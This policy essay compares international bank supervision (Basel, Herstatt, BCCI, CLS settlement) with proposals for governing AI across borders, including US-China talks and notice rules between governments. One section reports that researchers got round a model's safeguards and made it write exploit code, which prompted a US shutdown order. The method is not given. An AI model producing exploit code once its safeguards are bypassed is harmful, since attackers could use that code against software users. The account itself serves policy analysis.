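In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, the law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009) made a more general case against relying on networks such as the Basel Committee. He urged more caution than enthusiasts, who believed that national regulators could govern the world effectively by working directly with each other, without a world government.

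The case against using banking as the model depends on what the regulators are trying to do. If every country gains from doing the same thing, as with a common format for incident reports, a network of regulators can work well because no country has much reason to break the agreement. A network does badly when a rule would benefit some countries much more than others, or when each country would like the rest to obey while it cheats. The officials in a network answer to their own governments, and the network can't compensate countries that lose from a rule or punish those that break it.

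Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends networks by citing what they have done on bank capital, accounting standards and the mutual recognition of drug regulation. Accounting and drug regulation are weak counterexamples, because companies and regulators both save work when countries accept the same paperwork. Bank capital is a better one, since a government could give its banks an advantage by regulating them laxly. But the 1988 accord owed more to American and British pressure than to the network.

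AI safety rules could run into both of Verdier's problems. A limit on the computing power used in training would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it started, so the United States would gain more than China. A rule requiring three months of tests for every new model might make both countries safer, but either could gain three months on the other by secretly skipping the tests.

### The United States and China in 2026

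The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a contest. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), President Trump has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that the leading nation "wins". American officials accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract abilities from American models, while China accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly. When Amodei called in September for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering".

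The two countries are also competing to lead in writing the rules. The leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) describes China as happy to fill a gap that Trump's policies left.

The United States and China have still agreed on a few things. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry described this round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), so the same meetings also covered tariffs.

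Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel and continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

In November, ahead of another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a week later, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the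 two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Verdier's argument fits these events well. Alerts and exchanges of testing methods require little of either government and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Chip controls, where one side's gain is the other's loss, were not negotiated, and neither government has offered to slow its own companies. Even the alert channel gives both sides a reason to cheat, because a government that reports an accident reveals a weakness to its main rival.

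The Basel Committee offers some grounds for optimism, since the Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China both belong to it. However, American regulators have leverage over Chinese banks that want to do business in New York, because those banks need their approval. Beijing cannot gain much leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic by threatening to shut them out, because both companies already restrict access to their models in China. Washington has slightly more leverage because Chinese models are gaining customers among American companies, but many of those models are free to download.

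The rivalry between the United States and China is the biggest problem for a worldwide supervisor, which would need both countries. Common standards could start among American allies, as long as the United States took part. Supporters of these standards would have to answer Trump's claim that rules for American companies help Chinese ones.

### How common rules can spread a mistake

Romano, a law professor at Yale, worries that when regulators do agree on a rule, they give banks in all their countries the same reason to adopt a particular strategy. If the strategy turns out badly, banks fail in many countries instead of one. Romano's main example is how Basel's risk weights treated home loans before 2008.

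| Use of $1,000 | Risk weight | Capital required at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | $80 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $40 |
| Highly rated mortgage-backed securities | 20% | $16 |
| US government bonds | 0% | $0 |

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays its owner out of the repayments on a pool of home loans. A bank with $40 of capital could lend $1,000 directly to a homeowner or buy $2,500 of these securities. If both investments earned 1% more than the bank paid to borrow the money, the mortgage would bring in $10 a year and the securities $25. But a 2% fall in value would cost the bank $20 on the mortgage and $50 on the securities, which is more than its capital.

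The low weights had made some sense in the 1980s, when American banks lent mainly to homebuyers with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many of the pools contained subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit who could often repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies still gave the securities high ratings, so the capital requirement did not rise with the risk.

The banks' exposure was international. In January 2007, banks from outside the United States sponsored $412 billion, or 58%, of the $714 billion in bank-sponsored, dollar-funded asset-backed commercial paper. This short-term debt typically paid for mortgage-backed securities and similar assets. When prices fell, many banks followed their risk models and sold similar assets at the same time, which pushed prices down further.

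Romano adds that banks held more mortgage-backed securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which were not subject to the Basel rules. This suggests, but does not prove, that the common rules caused the crisis. The 20% risk weight for highly rated securities in the United States came from an American regulation of 2001, before the second Basel accord adopted a similar approach. American banks under the same rules also held very different amounts, and those that created such securities tended to hold more. Romano accepts that banks often copy each other anyway, but argues that the Basel weights gave them an obvious asset to buy when they did.

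The problem was also limited to rules that favour some assets over others. Romano makes an exception for a simple leverage ratio like the one Volcker proposed, which would have required $50 of capital for every row of the table.

Romano's remedy, set out in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), is to let countries experiment. A country could depart from a Basel rule if officials from other countries approved. Those officials would then monitor the effects and withdraw permission if the departure made the global system riskier. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, also criticised the post-crisis reforms for ignoring how similar the largest banks had become.

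### Would shared AI tests have the same blind spot?

Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge has a 20% chance of missing it in a particular model. If five countries rely on the same test, there is a 20% chance that all five will miss the danger. If they use five unrelated tests with the same error rate, that chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. With five real tests, the chance would be somewhere in between, because testers read the same research and try similar questions. The extra tests would help only if the country that found the danger told the others or could stop the release itself.

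So far the evidence that this happens in AI is indirect. Mehta lists shared tests, along with shared training data, cloud providers and software tools, among the ways a weakness could affect several developers at once. The AI institutes' joint exercise gives a small example, since the AI judges were usually more lenient than human reviewers. If all the countries had relied on the same judge, they would have passed many of the same unsafe attempts.

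The Basel risk weights made a risky asset more profitable, whereas a gap in an AI test gives no one a financial reward for building a dangerous model. The gap may still affect where developers spend their safety budgets. If the shared test covers only hacking, as the American order does, a company in a hurry will probably do less safety work on biology.

This risk applies to common standards, to a worldwide supervisor, and to home-country supervision if other countries accept the American verdict. Host control would produce more variety in principle, but few hosts have the experts to design a good test. Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing on which dangers to test for and how to report the results, while using different tests. Romano also distinguishes common rules from practical cooperation, and notes that securities regulators help each other with investigations even though their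 countries' rules differ. AI regulators could likewise share incident reports without using the same test.

### Mehta's version of bank capital for AI

Mehta offers the most detailed reply to the objection that AI has nothing to measure. Mehta proposes adapting Basel III to models that developers use internally, often before anyone outside the company has access. A developer with a riskier model would have to accept tighter controls, such as independent tests or a limit on the number of users, rather than hold more money. National authorities would run the system with a common reporting format.

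The main formula estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

Exposure = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Computing power is the number of operations used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most independent system yet seen. Reach also runs from 0 to 1, and measures how many people and systems a model could affect relative to the most widely used model.

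Mehta's example is a research agent that about 400 employees use. The agent can also write to software that feeds into the company's products. The computing power and exposure below are in trillions of trillions of operations.

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 300 | 300 |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Exposure | 31.5 | 63.75 |

In this example, the strictest controls start at a score of 50, so they would apply to the model under the cautious estimate but not under the best estimate. Mehta would use the cautious estimate, which gives developers a reason to disclose more and narrow the range. Two other scores measure how much testing the model has had and how reliably it behaves under pressure. An hour of testing by the company's own staff counts for less than an hour by an outsider with the same access.

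The inputs to the exposure score are much less reliable than a bank's accounts. If an evaluator put the upper limit for reach at 0.19 instead of 0.25, exposure would fall to about 48 and the model would avoid the strictest controls. The score can also fall when the model has not changed. If another company released a product with twice the reach of the previous leader, this model's reach would halve to 0.125 and its exposure would drop to about 32. Reach is also hard to judge in advance, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face break-in. Mehta would set a minimum reach for powerful models, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

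Mehta acknowledges that the thresholds are only illustrative and that the figures could give false assurance. Developers would have an incentive to choose flattering numbers, as banks did when regulators let them calculate their own risk weights. Basel III now limits how much banks can gain from doing this. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own model cannot reduce the total below $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes a similar safeguard, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and outside audits.

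Romano's objection also applies to the formula. If every country adopted it, they would all give too low a score to the same kinds of dangerous model, such as a small model trained with little computing power but good at designing pathogens. Mehta would let a worrying test result trigger tighter controls whatever the score, but that would catch such a model only if the testers had thought to check whether it could design pathogens.

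## Whether home authorities warn others before they act

Regulators can accept a foreign lead authority more easily if it warns them before it does something that affects their own people, such as closing a bank or withdrawing an AI model. Foreign banks had no time to prepare when German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt in 1974, and neither did the Dutch government when American officials restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

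### Herstatt's last day

Herstatt was a private bank in Cologne with assets of a little over DM2 billion. It traded heavily in currencies and bet wrongly on the dollar, which swung sharply in 1973 and 1974. By June 1974 it had lost about DM470 million, more than ten times its capital of DM44 million. It was only the 35th largest bank in Germany, and Norman (2015) writes in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* that its failure should have been a local matter.

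Herstatt's currency trades made its failure an international problem. A bank that sells marks for dollars pays the marks in Germany and receives the dollars in New York, where the business day starts hours later. Herstatt failed on Wednesday 26 June, after other banks had paid it marks but before it had paid them dollars.

| Frankfurt | New York | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the day | Before or around the start of business | Trading partners paid marks to Herstatt and could no longer cancel the payments |
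| 3.30 p.m. | 10.30 a.m. | German authorities closed the bank and ordered its liquidation |
| Soon afterwards | Late morning | Chase Manhattan, which handled Herstatt's dollar payments, suspended all of them |
| Evening | Rest of the business day | Other New York banks began to hold back payments until they had received what others owed them |

The closure almost certainly happened at 3.30 p.m. in Germany, though some accounts say 4.30. Banque de France (2023) gives 3.30, as does Sharma in *The Crisis That Changed It All*, who puts the time in New York at 10.30 a.m. The accounts that say 4.30 also give 10.30 for New York. New York was on summer time that June and West Germany was not, so the gap was five hours instead of the usual six. The 4.30 figure probably comes from someone adding six hours to the New York time.

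Galati (2002), in *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank*, puts Herstatt's unsettled trades at about $200 million. Banks that had already paid Herstatt in marks became unsecured creditors and had to wait a long time for whatever the liquidators could recover.

The damage then spread to banks that had never dealt with Herstatt. Over the next three days, the value of transfers through New York's main system for international payments fell by an estimated 60%. On 1 July, the New York banks gave themselves the right to recall a payment the next morning, so nobody who received dollars could be sure of keeping them overnight. London's banks complained that this was causing severe trouble there. Norman quotes a report that Schroders, a London merchant bank, needed half a day to raise six-month deposits, which had previously taken it five minutes. The disruption eased only after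 the major central banks signalled that they would lend enough to keep payments moving.

Neither Norman nor Galati mentions any German warning to New York or London. The timing suited Germany, whose banks had finished business for the day. The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past* describes the episode as exposing a lack of coordination among national supervisors.

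The German authorities had a reason to keep quiet. If foreign supervisors had known that morning and told their banks, those banks would have held on to their marks, and Herstatt might have collapsed before the authorities were ready. Closing Herstatt after New York had finished for the day, or at a weekend, would have avoided the problem without a public warning. But more dollars would then have gone from Herstatt's account to its trading partners, leaving less for its other creditors, many of them German.

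### What one bank stood to lose

Suppose a London bank agrees on Monday to sell Herstatt DM25 million for $10 million. On Wednesday morning it pays the marks in Frankfurt. Chase then blocks the $10 million in New York. If the liquidators pay creditors half of what Herstatt owed them, the London bank loses $5 million.

If Herstatt had failed on Tuesday, before either side paid, the London bank would still have had its marks and would only have needed another seller of dollars. If the price of a dollar had meanwhile risen to DM2.55, buying $10 million would have cost an extra DM500,000, or about $200,000. The loss from a closure one day later would have been 25 times as large.

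The risk that one side of a trade pays and the other does not is called settlement risk, or "Herstatt risk". It can be very large even at a sound bank, because banks exchange the full value of every trade and can owe each other several times their capital in a day.

### One repair took months and the other took 28 years

The central bank governors set up the Basel Committee about six months after Herstatt closed. The failure of the American bank Franklin National in the same year had added to the pressure, according to the BIS's *History*. The Committee gave supervisors a regular place to talk, and its Concordat eventually asked home authorities to warn hosts of trouble. Warnings could reduce surprises, but a bank could still pay out marks in the morning and not receive the dollars it was owed that afternoon.

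Fixing that required changes to the payment systems. Many of them completed the day's payments only at closing time, and systems in different time zones were seldom open at the same time. A bank paying yen in Tokyo could wait up to 12 hours for its dollars. A central bank survey in 1995 found that banks were often exposed for longer, commonly waiting at least one or two business days between losing the right to cancel their own payment and receiving the other currency. They could need another day or two to confirm that the money had arrived.

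When authorities closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991, British and Japanese trading partners lost money much as Herstatt's had. Governors of the leading central banks agreed on a strategy in 1996, and a group of large banks set up CLS Bank the following year. It began operating in September 2002. Schenk's *Moving Money* (2024) attributes part of the delay to the persistence of a 19th-century arrangement in which banks settle through accounts they hold with one another.

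CLS settles both sides of a trade at the same moment or settles neither:

1. Members send in their trades, normally by midnight Central European Time.
2. At 6.30 a.m., CLS tells each member the net amount that it must pay in each currency. A bank that owes $100 million and expects to receive $90 million pays in only $10 million.
3. Members make these payments between 7 a.m. and noon, while most of the payment systems involved are open.
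4. For each trade, CLS takes the currency sold from the seller's account and credits the currency bought, as a single step.

If Herstatt had been a CLS member and had failed before its dollars were available, CLS would not have released the London bank's marks. The London bank would have had to find its dollars elsewhere, which would have cost it closer to $200,000 than to $5 million. CLS also requires each member to keep its total balance across all currencies at zero or above, and applies a margin in case exchange rates move during the morning. If rates moved so sharply that a failed member still owed money, the surviving members would share the loss.

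CLS started with seven currencies and now settles 18, but much of the market remains outside it and similar systems. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), published in the BIS's quarterly review, reports that on an average day in April 2025, banks settled $5.2 trillion, or 36% of the total, through systems that pay both sides together. Another $7.6 trillion, or 54%, had partial protection. Much of this was money moving inside one banking group, which is usually safe but can get stuck if a national authority ring-fences part of the group. The remaining $1.4 trillion, or 10%, had no protection.

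A quarter of the unprotected amount could have gone through a system that pays both sides at the same time but didn't, partly because of missed deadlines. For most of the rest, the trading partner had no access to such a system, or the system did not handle the currency or type of trade. The unprotected share has still fallen since 2006, from 32% to 15%, leaving out transfers within groups to make the figures comparable. Most of the fall came from banks offsetting what they owed each other before paying. The share settled through systems that pay both sides at the same time rose only from 54% to 56%.

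CLS also does not remove the fear that leads banks to delay ordinary payments. Norman points to significant delays in Britain's main payment system in October 2008, just before the government rescued two large banks. Banks that expect a failure but don't know when it will come still have reason to pay late.

### Why supervisors tell each other so little

A regular committee makes it easy for supervisors to warn each other, but a supervisor may still prefer to keep quiet or understate the problem. *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, by Holthausen and Rønde, models this with a bank that operates in two countries, each with a supervisor that cares only about its own country. The supervisors exchange information through what economists call cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send and that the other side cannot verify.

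In a simplified example with invented numbers, a parent bank has lost between zero and €100 million, with every amount equally likely. The home authority knows the amount, but the host authority has to decide without this figure whether to close the local subsidiary.

The host would gain from closing the subsidiary if the loss were above €40 million. The home authority wants to keep using the subsidiary's cash, so it favors closure only if the loss is above €60 million. Each country's gain or loss from closure is the difference between the bank's loss and that country's threshold. If the bank lost €50 million, closure would leave the host €10 million better off and the home country €10 million worse off.

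If the host believed exact figures, the home authority would report a loss of €50 million as €35 million. The host can work this out, so it has no reason to believe an exact figure, but it can still believe a cruder message. When the loss is above €60 million, the home authority will truthfully say "close it", because both authorities want the subsidiary closed. Otherwise it will say "leave it open", which tells the host only that the loss is between zero and €60 million, or €30 million on average. This average is below the host's own threshold, so it leaves the subsidiary open. If the true loss is between €50 million and €60 million, the two countries together would have been better off closing it.

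If the home authority wanted closure only for losses above €90 million, even the crude message would fail. The host would take "leave it open" to mean an average loss of €45 million, which is above its own threshold. It would therefore close the subsidiary whatever the home authority said, even if the true loss was €5 million.

Holthausen and Rønde prove the general result that supervisors cannot reach the best closure decisions unless their countries' interests match perfectly, and that decisions improve as those interests get closer. The bank can exploit the mismatch by choosing where to invest. In the example, it could keep its riskiest loans at home, where the authority that sees the losses would prefer to understate them.

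Rønde and Holthausen's 2005 version of *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* also considers giving the decision to a supranational supervisor with no information of its own. This can work better when national interests differ widely. In the second case above, a supervisor that counted both countries equally would want to close the subsidiary only if the loss exceeded €65 million. It could act on the home authority's message, because the average loss of €45 million is below that threshold. Compared with never closing the subsidiary, the supervisor's decisions would gain the two countries €6 million on average, while the host authority's decisions would cost them €30 million. This supports the case for an international supervisor, but only if governments would let it weigh their interests equally.

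Real supervisors may be more honest because they will need each other's help again, but the 2008 crisis showed that this incentive was often too weak. In the World Bank paper *Cross border banking supervision*, D'Hulster lists poor cooperation among supervisors as one of the weaknesses the crisis exposed, and looks for the cause in the conflicting incentives of home and host authorities.

### Anthropic's models in June 2026

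Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon warned the US government, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

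At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June (11.21 p.m. in The Hague), Anthropic received an export-control order barring any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. This included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Kahn had reported the shutdown by 12.25 a.m. in New York, early on Saturday morning in Europe (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

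A member of the Dutch parliament later asked whether the government had known of the decision in advance, and how the Americans had informed or consulted the Netherlands and the EU. Aerdts answered on 31 August that the Dutch cabinet had received no advance notice. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic's accounts of the episode mention no warning to the institute.

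The US government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

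Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be about a way around the safeguards. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled product reaches people who should not have it (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

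Officials had a reasonable case for acting fast. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. Officials had just learned of one way around those safeguards and could not know within a few hours how much more it made possible.

Anthropic replied that the danger was small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, federal testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the order did little for security, but officials would have needed time to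 find that out.

Neither side's argument explains why the United States did not tell its allies beforehand. A public warning could have prompted attackers to try the method while they still had access. A confidential call to a few foreign officials an hour or two earlier would have carried much less risk, though each additional call would have made a leak more likely.

On 26 June, the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic made several security commitments, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access to Mythos then. Anthropic also promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. That promise is part of its plan for working with the US government, so other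 countries would still depend on the US government to pass on the warning.

Herstatt's trading partners lost money, whereas most of Anthropic's customers abroad lost a product they had used for three days. Aerdts expected little damage to Dutch businesses, because other good models were available and the Americans had lifted the restrictions. But Aerdts warned that another such decision could have a different effect, and that Europe has no model of its own at the level of Fable or Mythos.

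After Herstatt, banks became wary of smaller trading partners, and some cut them off. The Dutch cabinet similarly urges caution about relying on a non-European company's model to find security flaws. A Dutch cybersecurity law that took effect on 15 August also requires the organisations it covers to have continuity plans, and Aerdts says these must account for the loss of a frontier model. A hospital that can switch to a second supplier has some of the protection that CLS gives a bank, because it no longer depends on a foreign regulator's warning. However, a second American model could disappear under the same kind of order.

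### How financial regulators shared what they knew about Mythos

Two months earlier, in April, financial regulators had handled an earlier Mythos model very differently. The FSB began gathering information from its members about the risk that the model would help attackers break into financial systems, to share with other regulators and central banks. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that officials discussed the model at that week's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. Some were concerned that countries outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to it. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who leads the FSB's main committee on risks, said the aim was "that everybody is working with the right information".

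Holthausen and Rønde's model helps explain why this was easier. An attack on a bank in Frankfurt or Toronto could quickly cause losses in New York, so American officials had little to gain from withholding information from foreign supervisors. Macklem also said there was no immediate attack or crisis, so sharing information didn't require anyone to delay a decision or reveal one in advance. The FSB could draw on contacts its members had built over years, and its regional groups reach about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership.

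But the FSB could share only what its members had, and few outside the United States could test the model. The FSB's role is also limited to finance, so it would not normally contact a hospital regulator or a data protection authority. On 31 August, its chairman, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to make the safe release of frontier models a priority, while the FSB (2026) said it was still considering what it could do within its own mandate. The April exchange also did not lead to a warning for the Dutch cabinet in June, when a different part of the US government made the decision.

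### What a notice rule would need

Governments could agree that a home authority must tell hosts before it restricts a model that their people use. To have made a difference on 12 June, the rule would need to settle at least these points:

1. *The trigger.* It should be an event that both sides can recognise, such as an order that will cut off users in another country or force a developer to withdraw a model. A duty to report "serious concerns" would leave the home authority to decide what was serious.
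2. *The time.* Two hours' notice might be enough for a cybersecurity agency to prepare. In a real emergency, the home authority could notify hosts when it notifies the company, and explain afterwards why it could not wait.
3. *The recipient.* Each country should name one office that answers at night and at weekends. The June order reached Anthropic late on a Friday evening in Europe.
4. *The contents.* Hosts need to know which model is affected, who will lose access, when, and for roughly how long. They also need the general type of problem, such as a failed safeguard or stolen weights, so they can judge whether people should stop using copies or similar models too.
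5. *Secrecy.* Recipients would have to keep the notice from companies and the public until the order took effect. The home authority could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.
6. *The end of the restriction.* Hosts should hear when access will return, on what conditions, and whether their own organisations will have to wait longer than those in the home country.

The rule should also require other countries' authorities to warn the home authority. When Indonesia blocks a chatbot, for example, the developer's home authority may be able to help find the fault. A government could adopt this rule without changing its deadlines for companies to report their own incidents to regulators.

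An agreement like this would be easier to check than most promises about AI. Users notice when a model disappears, so a host can compare the time of the notice with the time of the shutdown, which makes the notice more credible. It would be much harder to discover that a home authority had found a danger in an unreleased model and kept quiet, so governments might do best to begin by agreeing to give notice of orders that cut off access.

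National security would be the hardest exception to limit. The United States used security powers in June and would probably want to exempt them, but the rule would then not cover the case that prompted it. A narrower exemption could let a government withhold its reasons but still require it to name the model and say when it will act. If Washington accepted that, the Netherlands could promise the same notice in return before it restricts exports of ASML's chip-making machines, on which American chip companies also depend.

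## Whether anyone oversees the whole of a firm spread across countries

A home authority can warn others only about what it knows. Before two large banks failed, Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 and the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1991, no authority knew enough about them. Each group included a holding company in Luxembourg, where the law exempted such companies from supervision, and officials elsewhere treated supervising it as someone else's job.

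### Banco Ambrosiano

Banco Ambrosiano, in Milan, was Italy's largest private bank. It owned a company in Luxembourg, Banco Ambrosiano Holding, which borrowed from foreign banks and had subsidiaries in Latin America. When the group collapsed in the summer of 1982, $1.3 billion was missing, according to TIME's *A Moral Duty* (1984).

The Italian authorities rescued only the bank's Italian business. They persuaded seven banks to take it over and leave out everything that belonged to the Luxembourg company (SDA Bocconi, 2023). *Banco Ambrosiano*, an Italian parliamentary record, shows that the exclusion was deliberate. On 5 July, the commissioners running the bank stopped it from lending more to its foreign affiliates. A Luxembourg subsidiary was soon in default on up to $500 million, according to *New bank plan*, a news report from that August. In 1984, the Vatican, whose own bank had dealt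 with Ambrosiano, agreed to pay the creditors $244 million.

Luxembourg did not step in either. GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the failed company was technically a holding company, not a bank, so neither country supervised it. The 1975 Concordat had recognised that countries might define banks differently and leave gaps in supervision, but it did not set out what supervisors should do when they found one.

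The central bank governors asked the Basel Committee to fix this, and the 1983 revision deals with two structures. If a bank owns a holding company, as Ambrosiano did, the bank's home authority must make sure that someone adequately supervises the holding company and its subsidiaries, or else forbid the arrangement. If a holding company sits at the top and owns banks in several countries, as at BCCI, the authorities that supervise those banks should "endeavour to coordinate" their work, but no single authority is responsible for the whole group.

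### How BCCI avoided having a home authority

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972 with money from Middle Eastern investors and Bank of America. By the end it operated in 69 countries and had about $20 billion of assets. These figures come from *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, by Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, which began as testimony to Congress in 1991. Corrigan was then chairman of the Basel Committee and president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

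The numbers of offices below come from a House of Commons debate in Hansard (1992), the record of the British parliament.

| Part of the group | Legal home | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI Holdings | Luxembourg | None of its own; it owned the rest |
| BCCI S.A. | Luxembourg | 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain |
| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | 63 branches in 28 countries |
| Other subsidiaries and affiliates | Various | 255 offices in 28 countries |

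BCCI did little business in either Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked in London. After Bank of England examiners spent a week at BCCI in December 1985, one of them wrote in a memo that the real head office was on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street, where Abedi and other managers ran $15 billion of assets. The memo appears in *The Regulators* (1992), part of a report by US senators Kerry and Brown for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

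Luxembourg's regulator was supposed to lead the supervision of BCCI, but it complained that 98% of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction, and it had no right to see the records in London. The Bank of England was better placed to supervise the group. In 1982 it tried to make BCCI set up a British company that it could supervise, but Abedi refused, according to The Independent. Three years later, Luxembourg suggested much the same thing, but the Bank of England was unenthusiastic. Brian Quinn, one of its directors, later told a parliamentary committee that "you become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

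Quinn's answer makes sense for a single authority, because the lead supervisor gets the blame if something goes wrong. But if every authority reasons this way, the banks that most need a lead supervisor are the least likely to get one.

British law also made it easier for the Bank of England to leave the matter to Luxembourg. Under the Banking Act 1979, it could accept a foreign authority's approval of a bank as sufficient. In 1980 it gave BCCI the lower of two kinds of licence. Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who later led the British inquiry, thought the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged" to refuse a licence when it could not find out how a group did business. But he noted that nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice by BCCI in 1979.

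### How the losses stayed hidden

By 1985, losses from BCCI's own trading in the markets had almost wiped out its capital. The bank had lent huge sums to a few customers who did not repay. The auditors Price Waterhouse eventually found that BCCI had left deposits off its books, invented loans, bought its own shares through front men and persuaded customers to sign false confirmations. It had also sent money in circles through its affiliates.

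Until 1987, BCCI divided its audit between two firms. Price Waterhouse checked the Cayman bank and Ernst & Whinney checked the Luxembourg one. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this helped. Suppose the Luxembourg bank has lent $100 million to a shipping company that cannot repay:

1. The Cayman bank lends $100 million to a front man.
2. The front man sends the money through two affiliates to the shipping company.
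3. The shipping company repays the Luxembourg bank in full.

The auditor in Luxembourg sees a customer who has repaid a loan, while the auditor of the Cayman bank sees a new loan with signed papers and no missed payments. The group has still lost $100 million, but an outsider would need both sets of books to discover it.

BCCI also used front men to buy a bank in Washington, later called First American. In 1981, the Federal Reserve approved the purchase after the buyers and their lawyers assured it that BCCI was not paying. In fact, BCCI lent the buyers more than $1 billion against their shares.

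### The college of supervisors

When no other authority would take charge of BCCI, Luxembourg pressed for a supervisory college. According to Kerry and Brown, the authorities formed the college in 1987, but it did not meet until April 1988. It began with Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland, and Hong Kong joined in 1989. The Independent counts eight countries, probably including others that joined later.

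At that first meeting, officials from BCCI and partners from Price Waterhouse told the supervisors about the bank's largest loans, including those secured by First American's shares. Bingham found that the supervisors did not examine the loans in detail, set a timetable for reducing them or ask when BCCI would do so. They discussed inviting more countries, perhaps including the United States, but Swaleh Naqvi, who soon succeeded Abedi, objected that a bigger college would be unmanageable.

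Naqvi had good reason to keep the Americans out. The college now knew that BCCI had lent heavily against First American's shares, and the Federal Reserve knew that the buyers had promised not to borrow from BCCI. Each fact looked harmless alone, but together they showed that someone had lied to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve did not get firm evidence of the loans until December 1990, two years and eight months after that meeting.

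In the spring of 1989, Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest. It also had evidence that BCCI had paid out loans without the approval of its central credit committee. Neither the British nor the Luxembourg authorities asked for any particular action, and Price Waterhouse approved the accounts again.

### From the first warnings to the closure

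| Date | What Price Waterhouse reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| By March 1990 | In two meetings, doubts about BCCI's honesty | Roger Barnes, the Bank of England's head of banking supervision, did not tell its Board of Banking Supervision |
| 18 April 1990 | Some transactions were "false and deceitful", and the extent of the fraud was unknown | The Bank of England let BCCI stay open with support from Abu Dhabi |
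| 3 October 1990 | A large number of additional problem loans | BCCI, its owners and European authorities discussed a restructuring |
| 22 June 1991 | Fraud on a significant scale, involving many people inside and outside the bank | The Bank of England decided to close BCCI |

Under the arrangement of April 1990, Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family put in nearly $400 million of new capital, raising their stake from about 30% to 77%. They also agreed to cover BCCI's losses. Price Waterhouse approved the accounts for another year. BCCI moved its headquarters and records from London to Abu Dhabi, which later kept many documents and witnesses from American and British investigators.

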